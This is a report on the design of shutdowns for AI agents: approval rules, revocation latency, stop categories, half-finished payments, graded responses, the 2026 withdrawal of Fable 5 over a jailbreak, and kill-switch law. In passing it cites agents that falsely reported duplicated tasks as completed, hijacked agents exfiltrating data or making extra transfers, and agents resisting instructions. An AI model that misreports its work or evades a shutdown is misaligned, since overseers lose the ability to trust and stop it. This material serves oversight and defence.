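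If one named person decides, the company misses a share p of the necessary stops and wrongly stops the agent on a share q of the false alerts. If either of two people can stop the agent, the company misses a necessary stop only when both people miss it, which has probability p². A wrongful stop happens when at least one of them makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q².

If both people must agree to a shutdown, the chance of missing a necessary one rises from p to 2p − p², because either person's failure is enough to prevent it. The chance of a wrongful shutdown falls from q to q², because both people have to make the mistake.

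If any two of three people can order the stop, the stop fails when at least two of them fail to order it. There are three possible pairs, so exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³. The same reasoning gives 3q² − 2q³ for wrongful stops.

The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real.

| Who must order the stop | Missed stops | Wrongful stops | Missed in 100 real alerts | Wrongful in 9,900 false alerts |
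| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One named person | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.99% | 1 | 197 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 19 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 2.8 | 3 |

A so-called one-person stop is usually closer to the second row than the first, because several duty staff can each trigger it. If ten people can, the chance that at least one of them does so on a false alert is 9.6%.

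### What a second approval is worth

Over those 10,000 alerts, requiring both people to approve a shutdown instead of either one causes 18 more missed stops and prevents 196 wrongful ones. Requiring both is better only if a missed stop is less than 196/18, or about 10.9, times as harmful as a wrongful one.

For the general rule, let e be the share of alerts that are real, M the cost of a missed stop and W the cost of a wrongful one. The expected cost per alert is

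- either of two: eMp² + (1 − e)W(2q − q²)
- both of two: eM(2p − p²) + (1 − e)Wq²

Subtracting one expected loss from the other and dividing by two shows that requiring both people has a lower expected loss only when q(1 − q)(1 − e)W is greater than p(1 − p)eM. With e = 0.01, M/W must be below (0.0099 × 0.99)/(0.09 × 0.01), which is the same limit of 10.9.

The answer depends heavily on what share of the monitor's alerts are real. If only one in 1,000 is real, requiring both people is better unless a missed stop is more than 110 times as bad as a wrongful one. That ratio falls to about 1 if one alert in ten is real. A company whose monitor raises more false alarms therefore has more reason to require a second approval, and should reconsider the rule if the monitor improves.

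The limit also depends on p, which is hard to measure precisely. A company that pages an approver 50 times and gets five late answers can conclude only that the true rate probably lies between 3% and 22%. Over that range, the limit falls from about 34 to about 6.

Adding a third person and letting any two order a shutdown usually does more good than choosing between the two-person rules. Compared with requiring both of two people, the two-of-three rule prevents about 16 missed stops per 10,000 alerts and adds two wrongful stops. Compared with letting either of two people act alone, it adds 1.8 missed stops and prevents 194 wrongful stops. With these numbers, it does the least total harm of the four rules unless a missed stop is more than 108 times as harmful as a wrongful one, or less than about an eighth as harmful.

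Suppose that wrongly stopping one customer's invoice agent costs $200 in delayed work, while failing to stop it when necessary costs $50,000. A missed stop costs 250 times as much as a wrong one, so either of two people should be able to stop the agent alone. If wrongly stopping the whole service costs $2 million and a missed stop costs $10 million, the ratio is 5. The best rule is then to require two of three approvers, or both if the company has only two.

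The calculation leaves out the risk that someone with a stolen account requests a shutdown when there is no alert. That risk adds to the case for two approvals.

### Voting logic in industrial plants

Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for chemical and oil plants face the same choice with sensors in place of people. They describe it as a vote. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, written 1oo2, either of two sensors can shut the plant down, while 2oo2 needs both. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) gives figures for four arrangements of the same device. (SIS stands for safety instrumented system.)

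| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | False shutdowns compared with one sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2oo2 | 6.6% | 1/1,550 |
| 2oo3 | 0.43% | 1/520 |

The pattern matches the one for people, but p² would give 0.11% for 1oo2 instead of 0.14%. Testing probably explains the gap. A hidden fault becomes more likely as time passes since the last test, so two sensors tested on the same day are least reliable at the same time. If λ is the rate of hidden faults and t is the time between tests, one sensor is out of action λt/2 of the time on average. For a pair, the safety consultancy exida uses (λt)²/3, which is a third larger than the square of λt/2. Two approvers on the same night shift have a similar problem, since both are most likely to be asleep at four in the morning.

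Requiring two signals reduces false shutdowns far more for sensors than q² suggests for people. A sensor's false shutdown signal reveals the fault, so staff can usually repair the sensor before a second one fails the same way.

Kenexis recommends a single device if it meets the plant's targets for both errors, and extra devices only if it doesn't. Engineers don't always set both targets. The international standard IEC 61511 requires them to specify a rate of false shutdowns, but *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) reports that safety engineers are often preoccupied with failures on demand and unfamiliar with the false shutdown rate. A company writing a shutdown policy for AI could similarly neglect either error, depending on whether its safety team or its sales team writes the policy.

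Plants commonly wire shutdown sensor circuits so that a loss of power causes a shutdown, which means a sensor with a broken wire counts as a vote to stop. Under a two-person rule, an approver who doesn't answer has the opposite effect, because the system keeps running unless both people approve the shutdown.

A company could copy the plants by letting a shutdown go ahead unless the second person objects within ten minutes. This resembles OpenAI's 30-minute rule, under which a pause is expected unless staff can rule out a real problem. But a thief with one account could request a shutdown at four in the morning, and it would go ahead if the second person was asleep and didn't object in time.

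### Failures that affect everyone at once

The formulas underestimate how often ten people who can each stop the service would all fail to do so. They give one emergency in ten billion, but all ten people use the same login service, which will fail far more often than that.

Reliability engineers handle this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of a device's failures has a common cause and the rest are independent. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They suggest values between 11% and 20% for the main types of equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Earlier calculations for backup equipment may therefore have been too optimistic. The results varied widely, and some equipment had no common-cause failures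 at some sites and a great many at others.

Those figures are for valves and detectors, so they can't supply a value for people, but the same model applies. Suppose a fifth of each person's failures to act come from a login outage that blocks everybody, and a fifth of each person's wrongful orders come from a misleading alert that convinces everybody.

| Who must order the stop | Missed, independent | Missed, a fifth shared | Wrongful, independent | Wrongful, a fifth shared |
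| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One named person | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 2.7% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| Both of two | 19% | 17.3% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.03% | 0.22% |

A second approval protects much less against wrongful stops when the two people share some of their mistakes. Compared with requiring one person, requiring both makes a wrongful stop 100 times less likely if their mistakes are independent, but only about five times less likely if a fifth of their mistakes are shared.

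When a shutdown needs both people, shared causes of failure reduce missed stops because the failures overlap. If two approvers are unreachable on different nights, the company can't stop the agent on either night, but if one outage blocks both on the same night, the company can't stop it on that night only. A customer asked exida to explain the same effect in a system where four devices all had to act. Its calculated chance of failure fell as β (the share of failures with a common cause) rose.

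Shared causes barely change the break-even cost ratio between "either" and "both", from 10.9 to 10.7, because they reduce both the benefit and the drawback of requiring a second approval. They therefore give little reason to choose one rule over the other, but they are a strong argument for separate logins, independent checks and approvers in different time zones.

### The wait for an answer

So far, p has included any failure to act in time, whatever the deadline. To separate out the delay, suppose each person's response time follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes. Someone who hasn't answered yet will then take another 10 minutes on average, no matter how long they have already taken.

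If the system alerts n people at once, the first answer arrives after an average of 10/n minutes. The company waits an average of 10 minutes for one named person and 5 for either of two. If it needs both, it waits 5 minutes for the first and another 10 for the second, or 15 in all. If it needs any two of three, it waits 3.3 minutes for the first and another 5 for the second, or 8.3 in all.

These figures assume that the alert reaches everyone at the same time. If the second of two approvers hears about the problem only when the first requests a stop, the average wait is 20 minutes.

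Averages can mislead when the deadline is short. The 10% used so far for p, the chance of answering too late, corresponds to a deadline of 23 minutes. An agent emptying a bank account may have to be stopped within five minutes.

| Who must order the stop | Average wait | Missed with 23 minutes to act | Missed with 5 minutes to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One named person | 10 min | 10% | 61% |
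| Either of two | 5 min | 1% | 37% |
| Both of two | 15 min | 19% | 85% |
| Any two of three | 8.3 min | 2.8% | 66% |

With five minutes to act, the two-of-three rule is more likely to miss the deadline than one named person, even though its average wait is shorter. This is true whenever p is above one half, which here means any deadline under about seven minutes. NIST's caution about dual authorisation when someone must respond immediately therefore also applies to the two-of-three rule. People are too slow for such emergencies under any of the four rules, so a company needs a narrow automatic stop.

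Real response times are probably more uneven than this. The same person might answer in one minute at a desk and in an hour when asleep, which would lengthen the wait when both people must act and shorten it when either can.

### From the first bad payment to the last

Waiting for approval is only part of the time it takes to stop an agent. It also takes time to detect the problem and to get the order to the issuer or the bank's gateway. If nobody revokes the agent's tokens, the delay also includes the time until they expire.

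Suppose detection takes 10 minutes for the invoice agent. The harness renews each token after two thirds of its lifetime, so every token has at least a third left when the issuer starts refusing renewals. With 60-minute tokens, the last of the nine sub-agents' tokens expires an average of 56 minutes after refusals begin (20 minutes plus nine tenths of the other 40). With five-minute tokens, the average is 4 minutes 40 seconds. The third row uses a measured revocation time.

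| What ends the agent's access | Either of two | Any two of three | One named person | Both of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60-minute tokens run out | 71 min | 74 min | 76 min | 81 min |
| Five-minute tokens run out | 20 min | 23 min | 25 min | 30 min |
| Revocation takes 2.6 seconds | 15 min | 18 min | 20 min | 25 min |

If the company uses hourly tokens and doesn't revoke them, changing the approval rule from "both" to "either" cuts the 81-minute delay by 10 minutes, while changing to five-minute tokens cuts it by 51. Such a company should shorten its tokens' lifetime or start revoking them before it considers changing the approval rule. Once revocation takes seconds, the choice of rule accounts for 10 minutes of a 25-minute delay.

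Software can do a lot in ten minutes. In Parakhin's comparison, a person making about one request a second could make 60 unauthorised requests in a minute, while a large cloud system could make 600,000. For a fast agent, M therefore grows with every minute of waiting.

### How long revocation takes in practice

The 2.6 seconds comes from *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026). They built a broker, a program that holds the credentials for cloud systems and makes approved changes on an agent's behalf. The broker checks for revocations every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to begin refusing requests. When it couldn't reach the revocation service, it refused everything once the last answer it had stored was five seconds old.

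Those times cover requests still waiting at the broker. A credential the broker has already created has its own lifetime. This was 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest Amazon allows. The agent never receives these credentials, but a thief who stole one from the broker might have up to 15 minutes to use it.

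Some widely used keys take much longer to stop working. For *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, published in May 2026, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none succeeded. Over ten trials, the deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An attacker who sent requests faster might have been able to use the keys for longer.

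Google tells users in its console that a deleted key can no longer make requests, but gives them no way to check when that becomes true. It declined to fix the delay, which it regards as a known property of the system. Yet deleted service account keys, another kind of Google credential, stopped working in about five seconds, and a newer kind of Gemini key in about a minute. Leon recommends treating deletion of the older keys as a 30-minute operation. An agent that uses one of these older keys typically keeps its access after the shutdown order for slightly longer than the 15-minute wait for two approvals.

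Even a four-second delay in cutting off access can be too long. Leon cites earlier research on Amazon's cloud, in which an access key kept working for about four seconds after it was deleted, and someone could use it in that time to create new credentials.

A company may also stop timing a shutdown too early, by treating a revocation as complete once it is received. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four tool gateways. They then blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways. That receiver still confirmed and stored every revocation, so the sender had no sign of trouble, but its gateways kept accepting the agents' old authority. In each round, 112 of 225 calls took effect. The experiment assigned 112 calls to the blocked gateways by design, so this share doesn't predict how often revocation fails.

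In a second test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. When the revocation was delivered normally, the gateways denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. With the fault, they allowed 344 calls, 145 of which changed files or database records. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a revocation is complete only when every gateway confirms it is enforcing the change and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further effects.

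### Detection and the speed of attackers

Detection can take far longer than everything after it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and victims found the evidence first in only 52% of cases. The figures cover intrusions of every kind, and many of the intruders were trying to stay hidden. If an attacker quietly copies files for two weeks, it hardly matters whether approval takes 5 minutes or 15. The number of approvers matters most when an agent does something conspicuous, such as paying strangers.

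Attackers can also move faster than people can approve a shutdown. TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* cites CrowdStrike figures for breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to others. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. With quick revocation and 10 minutes for detection, the invoice company could get two approvals and finish the shutdown in 25 minutes, just before the average intruder would reach other machines. None of the four rules could stop the fastest intruder in time. An automatic cut-off like the one Huang and colleagues propose could do so only if detection also took seconds.

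Many organisations don't know how long their own shutdown would take. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports answers from more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. Those answers are estimates, and some may cover only the time to give the order, leaving out the 56 minutes in which the last sub-agent can still make payments.

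## What a stop does to work in progress

A shutdown that takes effect within seconds can still do damage, because it may interrupt the agent halfway through a job. An expired token can interrupt a job as easily as a kill switch can, and requiring more people to approve the shutdown does not prevent this.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The definitions in the table come from *Stop Categories*, part of a manual by the robot maker Universal Robots. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for the invoice agent.

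| Category | On a machine | For the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End every process and revoke every token, wherever the work stands |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut the power | Start nothing new, finish or cancel the current payment, record the result, then end the processes and revoke the tokens |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt and leave the power on | Pause the harness, but keep its memory and tokens |

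According to Schneider Electric, a risk assessment and the machine's functional requirements determine which stop category it needs. For an agent, category 0 makes sense when money is leaving every second. Category 1 loses less work, but it needs a time limit of perhaps ten seconds, after which the process ends regardless. The harness should finish up without calling the model, because a hijacked model could use those ten seconds to make one more transfer.

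*Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, restricts Category 2 to changes of operating mode and excludes dangerous situations. The same restriction suits agents, because a paused agent's tokens still work for anyone who has copied them. A pause is reasonable while staff check a probable false alarm, but not when they suspect a hijacking.

Some software pauses don't stop the whole agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, a different action from the same step went ahead during the pause. For example, an invoice agent might ask permission for a large payment and, in the same step, email the supplier that the money is coming. The pause would hold back the payment but not the email.

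This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models on unmodified frameworks. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault had no effect. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass. It blocked all the violations Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change.

### When an abrupt halt causes the harm

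Abruptly halting a chemical plant may cause the explosion or toxic release that operators wanted to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Perez therefore describes plant shutdown as a sequence that engineers design in advance and trained operators carry out. Even when a US court halts work at a dangerous workplace, it can't bar the people needed to stop the work safely.

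An agent that controls plant equipment has this problem, and an office agent can have a similar one. Suppose an agent opens a company's firewall to install an update, planning to close it afterwards. If someone stops the agent in between, the network stays open to attackers until somebody notices.

The safe outcome should not depend on anyone acting, as with plant sensors that trigger a shutdown when they lose power. The opening in the firewall could be set to expire after ten minutes, whether or not the agent is still running. By analogy with the US rule about courts, an operator who revokes the agent's credentials should leave a separate, narrower credential for the clean-up.

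The comparison is weaker for the invoice agent, since a late payment rarely injures anyone. The main risk is that a stop leaves it unclear whether a payment went through.

### A payment missing from the ledger

At 10:19:58 the payment sub-agent's harness requests an $8,400 bank payment to a genuine supplier, and the bank accepts the request a second later. At 10:20 the operator ends the process and revokes the token, before the harness has recorded the payment. The supplier gets the money, but the company's ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid. After the restart, the agent reads the ledger and pays the invoice a second time.

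A network timeout leaves an agent with the same doubt about whether a request went through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how nine models handle it. The models did tasks such as billing customers and sending email on simulated services, while Li introduced faults and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. When a request had gone through but the reply was lost, the six frontier models nearly always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and often sent it again, causing duplicates in 56% of runs. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

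A more careful model can't fully solve this. Suppose the request either never reached the bank or is waiting in a queue and will go through in an hour. Until then, the bank's answers are the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that would pay again within half an hour if the request were lost will also do so if it is only late, and the supplier will be paid twice. Li proves this for any agent that relies only on checking. Waiting longer works if the company knows the longest possible delay. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, retrying after an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

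### Identifiers, checkpoints and reversals

A unique transaction identifier, called an idempotency key, prevents the second payment if the bank supports such keys. The harness attaches the key to its request, and the bank carries out at most one request with that key. When Li added this feature to every simulated service that needed it, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new one for the retry.

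A shutdown makes that mistake more likely. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the identifier from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and the time period. A restarted agent may have a new ID, and the time period will often have passed, so the bank would treat the repeated payment as new. Calculating the identifier from the supplier and the invoice number would be safer, because these stay the same after a restart. The bank also has to keep identifiers for longer than the shutdown lasts.

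The harness should save its progress before it sends the payment, recording the identifier and the status "pending", and again when the bank replies. Staff can then ask the bank about every pending payment before the agent resumes. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for AI-generated workflows, assumes that software which resumes interrupted jobs may run a step more than once, so the design checks the identifier before changing anything. The assumption is realistic, since Khan found that LangGraph, a widely used framework, repeated earlier actions when it resumed after a pause.

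If two payments go out anyway, the company needs a compensating action, such as a refund or a deduction from the next invoice. This doesn't fully undo the mistake, because the company is without the money in the meantime. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no equivalent of a refund. Staff or a separate program should carry out the compensation, because a hijacked agent told to reverse its own transfers could send the "refund" to the attacker.

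### A last check before the money moves

A transaction identifier does not stop a first payment that has lost its approval since the agent prepared it. To stop that payment, the service needs to check authority at the irreversible step. COMMITGATE did this in the coding test and stopped all twelve unauthorised publications. Santos-Grueiro also tested COMMITGATE with LangChain, another framework, where it refused 28 changes in 23 runs. Without the check, LangChain made those changes. The models had no chance to react between the loss of authority and the action, so better instructions would not have helped.

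Refusing an action this late does not have to end the job. In 42 runs, the agent could still have finished legitimately, for instance by updating outdated information. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them, and a small Qwen model in nine.

The check is harder when one organisation grants the approval and another carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use permit for one exact action. The permit can remain valid after a revocation until it expires, so it needs a short lifetime.

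In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) combine the final check with rules for recovery. A revocation blocks a payment only if it arrives before the system has recorded the payment as submitted. After that, nobody may issue a replacement until the payment provider confirms that the original did not go through and never will. They sent simultaneous requests to confirm and cancel the same payment in the test mode of Stripe, a payments company. The cancellation took effect in all 30 trials, and no charge went through.

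The strictest setting, which allows only the exact actions a user has approved, also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. A company might accept that drop for payments but not for reading invoices.

### From slowing an agent to suspending them all

An operator can also leave less work half finished by stopping less of the system.

| Response | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
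| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down, for example to one payment every ten minutes | All the work, at a lower speed | Harmful payments continue, but less often |
| Read-only access | Reading and matching invoices | The agent may leak what it reads |
| Block one tool, here payments | Everything except payments | The agent may misuse email or another tool |
| Suspend one agent | The work of the other nine | Other agents may have used its output |
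| Suspend all ten agents | Records and saved progress | The bank may still send payments it has accepted |

The order is approximate, since read-only access can disrupt more work than blocking payments alone. Shajari suggests further steps for a trading agent: lower limits, human approval of each trade, or permission only to make recommendations. McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, also distinguishes throttling, suspension and shutdown.

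Software outside the agent has to enforce each step. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework that sets out five levels of response for military AI agents, calls for removing the agent's access to tools, because the agent might find reasons not to follow an instruction.

Suspending one agent often comes too late. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a smart home in which an assistant had read a faulty schedule before the alarm was raised about it. Rejecting the schedule at its source still let through all 13 faulty lamp commands that followed. Blocking every device stopped them, but also stopped ten commands from a healthy automation agent. Because Airlock records what each agent has read, it could withdraw only the assistant's permission to control devices, which stopped all the faulty commands and none of the healthy ones. The design assumes that every action passes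 through it and that agents don't try to evade it, so the result is better evidence about faults than about a determined attacker.

An agent may also be working for two departments when one of them withdraws its authority. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the agent can continue working for the other only after switching to a permission that doesn't depend on the withdrawn authority.

Critics of graded responses point out that an operator with five options takes longer to act than an operator with one. A mild response can also leave a hijacked agent partly active. With read-only access, it could still open customer files and, if it can visit web pages, send their contents to an attacker by including them in a web address. In the smart-home test, the assistant that had lost only its device permission then gave about 33 answers affected by the faulty schedule.

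The critics are right about hijackings, but a company can address much of their objection by choosing its response in advance. If staff suspect an attacker, they should suspend all ten agents first and restore the harmless ones as they learn more. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise includes isolating selected systems even in its lowest class of adversarial incident. If the cause is a known fault, such as a tool rounding amounts wrongly, staff need only block that tool. If nobody knows the cause, it is safer to assume a hijacking.

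### Working without the agent

People hesitate to use a stop that will halt the business. Let r be the chance that a particular alert is real, and let M and W again be the costs of a missed stop and a wrongful stop. On average, leaving the system running costs rM and stopping it costs (1 − r)W, so stopping is cheaper when r exceeds W/(W + M). With the earlier figures for the whole service, M = $10 million and W = $2 million, an operator should stop it if the alert has at least a 17% chance of being real. If a fallback reduces W to $200,000, a 2% chance is enough.

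A business that rents its model needs a fallback even if it never shuts the model down itself. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in response to the US order of June 2026 and did not restore access for all customers worldwide until 1 July, 19 days later. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Losing an established model for that long would disrupt far more businesses.

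*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture that offers reduced service, such as fixed rules that run locally, when a remote model is unavailable. It also records the change so nobody mistakes the reduced service for the normal one. At the invoice company, a simple program could pay regular suppliers whose bank details haven't changed, while staff handle the rest. The staff would need their own bank logins, a supplier list they can open without the agent, and some practice.

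A second model provider helps when the first has an outage. But after a deliberate stop, a person should have to approve the switch, so that the harness doesn't undo the stop by changing models.

For some services, replacing the software is not enough. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After the agent was stopped, the plants would need days to recover, and only stored water or another supply would cover the gap.

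### What to keep for the investigation

Investigators need to establish what the agent did and what is still pending. None of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed fully specifies what an operator must preserve. OpenAI advises businesses to record at least who asked for the work, which agent did it, the relevant context and rules, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. It also recommends redacting or minimizing sensitive content.

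For the invoice agent, staff should also save the malicious invoice, the agent's notes, the queue of waiting requests and the identifiers of its tokens. If cutting the network has already contained the agent, they can copy the server's memory before switching off the power.

The bank's records are better evidence of payments than the agent's own report, because Li's agents often reported success after duplicating an action. Tong and colleagues advise treating a missing record as a sign that the history is incomplete, not as proof that nothing happened. If staff delete the list of pending payments when they clear the agent's notes for the restart, nobody will know which payments to check with the bank.

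## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

A company can rehearse a shutdown, time it and preserve the evidence without deciding who may order one or how much proof that person needs. Both questions arose publicly in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a flaw. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

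Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with tasks such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it.

Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. The often repeated 90-minute deadline comes from a source at Anthropic, who told Axios that the government set it in a 1 p.m. phone call and gave no details of the threat. The written order arrived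 at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

As written, the order barred access only by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government may have intended this wider effect. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

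Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to involve asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a different account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model.

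Later tests support part of Anthropic's case. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran those tests itself. They cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they can't rule out that the jailbreak would have unlocked something worse.

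On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

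The Commerce Department stopped the models on its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls there, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Restarting the models involved several agencies. The US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and that various agency heads then gradually approved the changes. It was therefore easier for the government to stop the models than to restart them, but it had not published in advance what would justify either decision.

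The order's legal authority was also uncertain. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, is more sceptical. A person who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer, never the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. A court might eventually agree with the essay, but Anthropic had to decide that evening whether to comply.

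### Stop buttons in existing law

Perez looked for rules on stopping AI in forty instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement, and of those, only the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent depends on, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once.

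Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider has to build the button, and the business using the system assigns the people who may press it. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to postpone it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so its owner could lawfully run it without a stop button even after the requirement takes effect.

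The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button. A business must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, but the business makes that judgement itself, often with little information beyond what the provider supplies. The European Commission can, however, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

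Article 14(5) also contains a two-person rule, but it applies to remote identification rather than shutdown. A business or public body that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a railway station, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.) If the second person doesn't answer, nobody gets detained because of the match. Article 14 doesn't require two people to press the stop button. A company could probably still require this, but it would have to show that its overseers can interrupt the system when they need to.

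Korea comes closest to letting one official order a stop. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency head could order a shutdown that the company has no means to carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the government with no dedicated body behind it would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system, though it funds research on how to implement Article 60.

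Vietnam's law, in force since March, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible state agency can itself order a suspension or recall.

The United States has only voluntary guidance on this point. Under MANAGE 2.4, an item in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, organisations should have working mechanisms and assigned responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. Neither this item nor NIST's later profile on generative AI specifies the number of approvers. The University of California, Berkeley has extended MANAGE 2.4 to agents, recommending automatic shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds and manual shutdown as a last resort. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent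 Writes the Policy* objects that this advice overlooks sub-agents that keep running after their parent stops.

### Missing authority or missing means

More law would help only if people fail to stop harmful systems because they lack the legal authority. The best available evidence on that question is Perez's study of AI incidents, in which nobody stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 cases (80%). Perez started with 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and dropped 187 because AI was incidental to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the cases independently.

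Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government bodies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut off access in 34.

In 340 of the unstopped incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but a legal or technical gap prevented it. Perez classed the gap as legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make others use it, and as technical if the technology still had to be built.

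| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Share that were legal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
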